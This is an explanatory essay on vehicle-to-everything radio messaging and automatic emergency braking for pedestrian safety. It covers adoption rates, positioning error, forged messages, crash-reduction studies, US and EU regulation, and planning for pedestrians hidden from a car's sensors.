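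Even if NHTSA had kept to its timetable, few encounters today would be between two vehicles with V2X. Carmakers would have started installing it in 2021 and put it in every new vehicle by 2023. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road, so the share of vehicles with V2X would then have risen by about 5.5 percentage points a year. By the end of 2026 it would have reached about 29 percent, and both vehicles would have had V2X in about 8 percent of two-vehicle encounters. The real figure would be somewhat higher because people drive newer cars more.

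American policy now relies on grants and voluntary adoption. In August 2024, the Department of Transportation published a plan to cover 20 percent of the national highway system by 2028 and all of it by 2036.

### Europe and China

In Europe, too, the choice of radio held up regulation. In March 2019 the European Commission adopted rules that favoured the Wi-Fi-based type, and in July the member states' governments rejected them. Volkswagen still fitted that radio as standard in the Golf from late 2019, mainly so cars could warn each other of hazards such as a breakdown or the end of a traffic jam. More than a million cars in Europe probably had it by the mid-2020s. If that is one car in 200, both cars are equipped in about one encounter in 40,000. Road operators in some countries have also put transmitters on the trailers that protect roadworks, and these are useful to every equipped car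 from the first day.

China chose a single radio type early, reserving 20 megahertz for C-V2X in 2018. In 2024 the government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilot projects that connect cars to roadside sensors and central computers. China relies heavily on public investment in the roads, which suits the early years, when few cars can receive messages from each other. In 2025, buyers of new cars in China, the United States and the European Union could still choose models without V2X.

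### Messages from people on foot and on bicycles

Cars broadcast standard messages several times a second, and standards bodies have written equivalents for people outside cars. SAE published its Personal Safety Message in 2017. It contains the sender's position, speed and heading, and whether the sender is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a road worker, and it can include a request to cross. ETSI's equivalent, the VRU (vulnerable road user) Awareness Message, dates from 2020.

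ETSI wanted devices to send as few messages as safety allowed. A device sends a new message when the person has moved more than 4 metres since the last one, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or turned by more than 4 degrees. It sends at most ten messages a second and at least one every five seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4 metres in 2.9 seconds, which is longer than the 2.4 seconds a driver needs at 50 km/h. This does little harm while the person keeps walking, because the car can calculate their position. If they start to slow down gently, at 0.6 metres per second squared, the phone sends a new message after about 0.8 seconds. By then, the driver's system may already have signalled the driver to brake, even though the pedestrian is going to wait.

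ETSI also lets people who walk together form a cluster, with one device transmitting for all of them. Without clustering, 100 people waiting at a crossing would send 1,000 messages a second if each sent ten. A device can stop transmitting when its owner is somewhere safe, such as inside a building or on a bus.

Nearly every pedestrian already carries a phone, but phones may not give road users the same head start that transponders gave TCAS, because ordinary phones cannot transmit directly to cars on the 5.9 GHz band. Their messages would have to travel through the mobile network, as in the simulations by Malinverno and colleagues, or by Bluetooth, which carmakers would need to support.

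Battery life is a smaller obstacle if the phone transmits only near traffic. If constant positioning and transmission use half a watt and the battery holds 18 watt-hours, an hour's walk uses less than 3 percent of the charge, but 16 hours of continuous operation use over 40 percent.

Privacy is harder to protect. A phone that broadcasts its position every few seconds could reveal to anyone with enough receivers where its owner lives, works and worships. Designers have dealt with this for cars by making them change identity often. The American design gives each car 20 digital certificates a week to rotate, and divides the records among several organisations so that none of them alone can tell which car used which certificate. Changing identity protects a pedestrian less on a quiet street, because if one identity disappears and a new one appears a metre further on, moving at the same walking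 speed, both almost certainly belong to the same person.

### Positions too rough to find the kerb

A phone under an open sky can usually determine its position to within about 5 metres, but a traffic lane is only about 3 metres wide. The error is larger in cities. A satellite receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, so a signal that bounces off a building arrives late and makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. Buildings also block the satellites on either side of a street, leaving those overhead and along it. The position is therefore less accurate across the street than along it, and distinguishing the pavement from the road depends on the position across the street.

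The table assumes that errors across the street follow a bell curve, with the standard deviation in the left-hand column. It gives the probability that the phone places a person on the wrong side of the kerb:

| Typical error across the street | Person on the pavement, 1 metre from the kerb | Person in the middle of the lane, 1.6 metres from the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 37% | 30% |
| 1 metre | 16% | 5% |
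| 0.5 metres | 2% | 0.1% |

With a position error of 3 metres, roughly typical of a phone in the open, a system would wrongly place more than a third of the people waiting near the kerb in the road, and would miss nearly a third of those actually in it. Averaging several readings does not help much, since a reflection from a building can distort them all in the same way for many seconds. The Tampa trial dropped its plan for pedestrians' phones partly for this reason.

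Correction signals from fixed stations can reduce satellite positioning error to centimetres where the receiver has a clear view of the sky, and some navigation software uses three-dimensional maps of buildings to work out which signals are reflections. Cars can also find their lane by comparing camera images with a detailed map. A phone in a pocket or handbag has a small, partly covered antenna and cannot use its camera, so pedestrians would probably still be located less accurately than other road users.

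### The pedestrian with a transmitter

In 2016 a member of a mailing list for safety engineers proposed a device that drivers would throw into the glovebox. It would broadcast the car's position, speed and heading to nearby vehicles and predict collisions. A cheap model would sound an alarm, and an expensive one would apply the brakes. Thomas (2016), in *TCAS for cars*, replied that he would buy one to carry as a pedestrian, so that he would never have to wait at a crossing again. He added that he could also stop the morning traffic outside his house with a device that simulated satellite signals.

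Stepping into the road to stop traffic is dangerous, but a person with a transmitter could stop the cars from the pavement without risk. The joke therefore describes a stronger version of the temptation pedestrians face when cars are certain to yield. It works only if the transmitter's message brakes the car automatically, since an alarm alone would only make the driver look up and see nobody in the road.

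One reply is that cars should accept only signed messages. In both the American and the European designs, an authority issues certificates to approved devices, and a receiver can check that a message came from an approved device and wasn't altered on the way. A certificate can also state what kind of road user it belongs to. A car's certificate, locked into a chip that is part of the car, would be difficult for a pedestrian to carry. Thomas could still carry a pedestrian's device, but cars would then identify him as a pedestrian and could apply the ordinary rules of priority.

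Signatures do not stop the simulated satellite signals, because an approved device that receives a false position still signs it. They also do not catch accidental faults, such as the wrong address that the Army helicopter's transponder sent for over a year. An authority can cancel the certificates of a device that other road users report, but only after the device has caused trouble.

The other reply is that a car should check each message against its own sensors. If a message places a stationary car 40 metres ahead on a clear, straight road, and the camera and radar find nothing there, the receiving car can ignore it. ACAS X makes a similar check on ADS-B broadcasts, but it uses a radio signal that reaches any aircraft with a working transponder within range, while cameras and radar mostly need a clear view. They cannot check the most valuable messages, which come from someone behind a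 parked van or around a corner. Two radios could measure the distance between them by timing a signal there and back, as TCAS does, but V2X messages today are mostly one-way broadcasts.

A car can still make some use of a message it cannot check, if it limits how strongly it reacts. For example, an unconfirmed message could make a car slow from 50 to 30 km/h for 50 metres. The car could then stop in half the distance if someone appeared, and a false message would delay it by about two and a half seconds. The car would brake hard only after its own sensors detected the person, so someone sending false messages could slow traffic but not stop it.

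## Automatic braking as the alternative to advice

Carmakers have mostly avoided the problems of compliance, shared equipment and forged messages by leaving the other road user out of the system. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a car's own sensors to predict a collision and brakes if the driver has not. It exchanges no messages with other road users. The closest equivalent in aviation is an autopilot that flies an RA, but the other aircraft's crew still receives a complementary instruction.

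### How a car decides to brake

A camera behind the windscreen, often together with a radar, detects objects ahead many times a second. Software classifies each object, follows it from one image to the next, and estimates whether it will be in the car's path when the car arrives. It can then calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. For a stationary object:

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × distance)

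A car travelling at 50 km/h needs only ordinary braking, 2.4 metres per second squared, to stop before a stationary object 40 metres ahead. It needs 4.8 at 20 metres and 8 at 12 metres, which is close to the most a car can manage on a dry road. As the required braking increases, a typical system sounds a warning, then brakes gently, and then brakes fully if the driver still does nothing. If the driver brakes too weakly, the system adds force. The driver can usually override it by steering or pressing the accelerator hard.

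Designers have to choose how long the system waits before braking, because a driver can often steer round an obstacle after it is too late to stop. In the earlier example, steering clear took 0.8 seconds at any speed. A system that waited until then would never brake for a driver who was about to change lanes, but it would achieve little. If the sensors and brakes together take 0.3 seconds to act, a car at 50 km/h would still hit a stationary object at about 33 km/h, and one at 100 km/h would hit it at about 84 km/h. To stop a car from 100 km/h, the system must act 2 seconds before impact, more than a second before the driver's last chance to steer clear.

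Braking too readily is also dangerous, since the car behind may not stop in time. NHTSA has investigated complaints that some Hondas and Teslas braked hard for no reason. The self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. Uber, which was testing the car, had disabled that system during computer control to prevent erratic braking. Volvo later simulated variations of the collision and found that its system would have prevented most of them.

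### The kerb example without a driver's reaction

In the kerb example, the car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and it covers 21 of them before the driver reacts. Without that reaction, it needs 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds' notice instead of 2.4. With 0.3 seconds added for the sensors and brakes, the comparison at different speeds is:

| Car's speed (km/h) | Notice a driver needs (seconds) | Notice automatic braking needs (seconds) | Where the pedestrian is when automatic braking must start |
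|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 m into the road |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.2 | At the kerb |
| 70 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 m short of the kerb |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 m short of the kerb |

Up to about 50 km/h, an automatic braking system hardly needs to predict what a pedestrian will do, because it can wait until they step off the kerb. A car travelling at 50 km/h that began to respond at that moment would slow to about 9 km/h by the crossing point, while one that relied on its driver would still be travelling at 50 km/h.

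This advantage disappears on faster roads or slippery ones. If rain limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs 1.7 seconds, and the pedestrian is still 0.8 metres short of the kerb. The system must then predict whether the pedestrian will stop, as an advisory system would.

### What AEB has done to real crashes

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched police reports from 16 American states with equipment lists that nine manufacturers supplied for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023.

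The analysts did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used another kind of crash to estimate how much each group was on the road. AEB does not prevent a car from being hit from behind, so the share of AEB cars among those hit shows roughly how common they are in traffic. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that on straight roads, 37.9 percent of the cars hit from behind had AEB, but only 20.5 percent of the cars that ran into the vehicle ahead did. The odds are 0.61 and 0.26, so cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about 58 percent less often than expected.

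That simple calculation flatters AEB, because new cars have fewer crashes for other reasons too. After allowing for the car's age, the driver, the weather and other conditions, the analysts obtained these reductions, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Crash severity | Running into the vehicle ahead, with AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user, with pedestrian AEB |
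|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

The first row covers every rear-end crash the police recorded, but only pedestrian and cyclist crashes with at least a possible injury, because police often receive no report of the others.

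The rear-end result is solid. A separate analysis in NHTSA's *PARTS* that used each vehicle's mileage found a 50 percent reduction in rear-end crashes. The effect grew from 45.5 percent for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6 percent for 2021–2023. Both figures are averages over cars that had the equipment, whether or not the driver had switched it off.

The effect on pedestrian crashes is much smaller and less certain. A car ahead is large, reflects radar well and usually stays in its lane, while a pedestrian is small and comes in from the side, often late. Estimates also differ. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a 27 percent reduction. The PARTS figure covers a wider range of cars and includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom earlier systems may have detected poorly. It probably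 better reflects what the average car of those years achieved, while the IIHS figure is closer to what a good system can do for pedestrians.

### The weakness at night

The IIHS study found no difference in the odds of a pedestrian crash between cars with and without pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night. According to Automotive Fleet's breakdown of the results, the odds fell by 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent under artificial light, and by similar amounts on roads with limits up to 35 miles per hour. They did not fall where the limit was 50 or more, or when the car was turning. The lack of benefit on unlit roads matters because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

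Automatic braking in newer cars still has trouble detecting pedestrians in the dark. AAA, the American motoring organisation, drove 2024 and 2025 models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult dummy crossing the road (*Fact Sheet*, 2025). After dark, the systems failed to detect the dummy about 40 percent of the time (Streetsblog USA, 2025). In some cases, dressing it in a high-visibility suit like those road workers wear made detection less likely.

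PARTS's 2026 analysis included too few crashes to rule out an effect of darkness on pedestrian AEB. In 7,447 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, it found no statistically significant link between the lighting and whether the car had pedestrian AEB. But PARTS estimated that it would have needed about 10,900 crashes to confirm a difference as large as the one in its data. People aged 15 to 19 made up an unexpectedly large share of those whom equipped cars hit, and PARTS suggested that teenagers may give the sensors less time by appearing suddenly.

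Heavier vehicles lag behind in automatic braking. IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and work pickups for the first time and rated many of them marginal or poor, though two electric delivery vans earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

### American and European rules

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard that requires AEB, including pedestrian AEB, on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds by September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h), detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 miles per hour (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

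Carmakers asked the agency to reconsider the rule, obtained minor changes in November 2024, and went to court in January 2025. Their trade association said the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without doing much for safety. The court suspended the case while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on false braking. Until it adopts the proposal, the 2029 deadline stands.

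Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. But that figure doesn't show how many could meet the new standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a car qualifies under a 2016 voluntary agreement if its system cuts its speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour. Many current systems do far better, but the new standard is much harder to meet.

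The European Union required AEB earlier than the United States, but its requirements are less demanding. New car models have needed AEB for other vehicles since July 2022 and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2024. Since July 2026 every new car must have both. The technical requirements come from a United Nations regulation, under which pedestrian detection is tested in daylight at speeds up to 60 km/h. At the higher speeds, a collision is allowed if the car has slowed enough. The regulation does not cover unlit roads at night, which the American standard tries to cover.

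### Braking for someone the sensors cannot detect

Suppose a car at 50 km/h passes one metre from a parked van, and someone comes out from in front of the van. The car's sensors first detect them at the van's outer edge, 1.9 metres from the middle of the car's path. An adult walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to get there, which gives the car time to stop. A child running at 3 metres per second takes 0.6 seconds, and the car hits the child at about 39 km/h. To stop for the child, the car would have to pass the van no faster than 19 km/h.

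An AEB system that reacts only to what it detects cannot solve this, because the car has to slow down before anyone appears. That requires weighing a possible collision against a guaranteed delay, much as ACAS X weighs a possible near-collision against the drawbacks of an alert.

*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applies a decision process of this type to cars. It uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the computer does not know the true state and assigns probabilities to the possible ones, including a pedestrian hidden behind an obstacle. This process chooses how the car should drive, and a separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) system brakes when a collision is about to happen.

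They tested the combination on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for rating new cars, and found it difficult to choose suitable penalties. One set made the car drive so cautiously that it never needed emergency braking, while another made it pass obstacles faster and need emergency braking every time to avoid a collision.

Whether an automatic system should slow a car beside a parked van depends on the penalty its designer assigns to a collision. Slowing to 30 km/h for 50 metres adds about two and a half seconds to the trip. If the designer treats a collision as equivalent to a million seconds of delay, and slowing down would prevent it, the car should slow whenever the chance of someone stepping out exceeds one in 400,000, which is probably the case for most parked vans in a city. If the penalty is 10,000 seconds, the threshold is one in 4,000 and the car will seldom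 slow. ACAS X's designers could tune their penalties against years of radar recordings, but nobody has comparable records of people standing behind vans.

ACAS X's method of reading its table also suits this problem less well, because it does not account for the information an action would reveal. A car that slows down or moves away from the van has more time to detect anyone there. Each extra metre of clearance gives the sensors another 0.7 seconds to detect a walking adult, or 0.3 seconds to detect the running child.

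Other researchers have avoided probabilities. Koschi, whose reachable sets were discussed under prediction, later worked with Matthias Althoff on including road users hidden from the sensors. Their method assumes that someone may be standing at the edge of every hidden area and limits the car's speed so that it could stop for them. That speed depends heavily on how fast the hidden person might move. If nobody exceeds the 2 metres per second that Koschi and colleagues assumed for pedestrians, the car can pass the van at 37 km/h. Allowing for the running child lowers this to 19 km/h, and the car would have to drive that slowly along every street lined with vans.

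Katz and colleagues cite research showing that, in very unpredictable settings, methods that fix a path in advance perform poorly compared with methods such as dynamic programming that account for information that may arrive later. Pedestrians are less predictable than airliners, so this favours the decision process if someone can supply realistic probabilities.

### What a radio message could add

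A message from the child's phone, or from a camera on a lamp post, would identify which van the car should slow down for. If the car slowed to 30 km/h on receiving the message, it would hit the running child at about 18 km/h instead of 39, and neither the driver nor the child would have to follow any instruction.

Messages can also reveal a hazard hidden behind another vehicle. Suppose a car is following a lorry at 100 km/h, and the lorry changes lanes to avoid a broken-down car 40 metres ahead. With AEB, the following car needs about 57 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 59 km/h. If the broken-down car had broadcast its position five seconds earlier, the following car could have slowed gently behind the lorry.

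There is little evidence from real roads. The American trials in New York, Tampa and Wyoming used messages to warn drivers, not to operate the brakes. The best-tested link between radio and automatic control is cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed using its own radar and messages from the cars ahead. In 2014, Milanés, Shladover and colleagues in California published tests with four production cars. With radar alone, small changes of speed grew as they passed down the line. With messages as well, the cars damped these changes and could follow only 0.6 seconds apart. The tests show that cars can use radio messages to control their speed closely, but the drivers had chosen to travel together and all the cars carried the same equipment.

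Two automated cars might also need to exchange messages to avoid swerving into each other. If two cars 1.8 metres wide meet head-on, they must move about 2.2 metres apart sideways to pass with a gap of about 0.4 metres. At a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, one car moving alone needs 1.05 seconds. If both move, to opposite sides of the road, each moves only 1.1 metres, which takes 0.74 seconds. If both move towards the same side, they stay on a collision course, as two climbing aircraft would.

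Coordination therefore gains 0.3 seconds here, but the messages would use up part of that. Cars broadcast up to ten times a second, so exchanging a restriction and a reply could take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The negotiated manoeuvres that engineers have tested take far longer. A convention that each car pulls towards its own edge of the road adds no delay. Messages would be worth the delay only if one car's edge was blocked, for instance by a cyclist whom the other car's sensors could not detect.

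### Signals from driverless cars to pedestrians

A driverless car could signal to a pedestrian that it is about to stop. Braking comfortably from 50 km/h to a halt, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 4.6 seconds. A pedestrian who trusts a signal given at the start of braking could begin to cross almost at once instead of waiting for the car to stop.

Tests suggest that most pedestrians manage without such a signal. In 2016, Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver in a car-seat costume so that the car seemed empty. Most people crossed in front of it with little trouble. Clamann, Aubert and Cummings tested displays on the front of a van in 2017 and found that people relied mainly on the van's distance, as they do with ordinary traffic. Both experiments used slow vehicles in places where people could easily watch them.

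Displays on cars may matter more once people have learned to trust them, which also makes a wrong signal more dangerous. Kaleefathullah and colleagues let volunteers in a simulator get used to cars with a display that lit up when the car was going to give way. When the display then lit up on a car that did not brake, some of the volunteers stepped out in front of it.

A sign on a car is also visible to people it isn't meant for. If the car is stopping for one pedestrian, another may think the sign is for them and cross into a lane where the next car is not stopping. A display that shows only what its own car is doing carries less of this risk than one that says "cross". In 2024 the driverless taxi company Waymo described roof displays of this kind. People in front see a moving pattern when the taxi is giving way, and drivers behind see the figure of a walking pedestrian. The figure could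 help prevent accidents in which a stopped car hides a pedestrian from a driver about to overtake it.

### Does automation make advice unnecessary?

Those who expect automation to replace advice have a strong numerical argument. AEB protects pedestrians who carry no equipment, so each car that has it helps from the day its owner buys it. If half of all cars have pedestrian AEB and it prevents 8.5 percent of their collisions with pedestrians, total pedestrian collisions fall by about 4 percent. At the IIHS figure of 27 percent, they fall by about 13 percent. If half of cars and a tenth of pedestrians could receive coordinated advice, it would cover 5 percent of encounters. Even perfect advice that everybody obeyed would then prevent at most 5 percent of collisions, assuming the people who carried the equipment were no likelier than others to be in an accident.

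Automatic emergency braking intervenes only in the last seconds before a collision. Automated driving could prevent the dangerous approach, because a computer that is never distracted can slow for every crossing. IIHS reports that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers.

The opposing view is that automatic braking solves the compliance problem for the car but not for the pedestrian. No brake can stop a car within a metre or two, and at 70 km/h or more the car must start braking while the pedestrian is still on the pavement. On such roads, the pedestrian's decision to wait protects them better than any system in the car. Dependable automatic braking may even encourage people to step into the road, as Millard-Ball predicted for driverless cars.

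This second argument is right about the pedestrian, but it supports a simpler system than TCAS. If the car always brakes in its lane, the pedestrian's device needs only one message, "wait", and doesn't have to coordinate with the car to choose compatible moves. "Wait" remains safe even if the car fails to brake. However, pedestrians in the Iowa experiments found such warnings annoying and often ignored them.

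Coordination would still help when the person is already in the road and the car cannot stop. In the earlier example at 70 km/h, a pedestrian had to keep moving to escape a braking car. "Keep walking" is the right response more often when the car brakes by itself in a straight line than when a driver might swerve. But the pedestrian has about a second to hear the instruction, believe it and move towards the far side of the lane as the car approaches.
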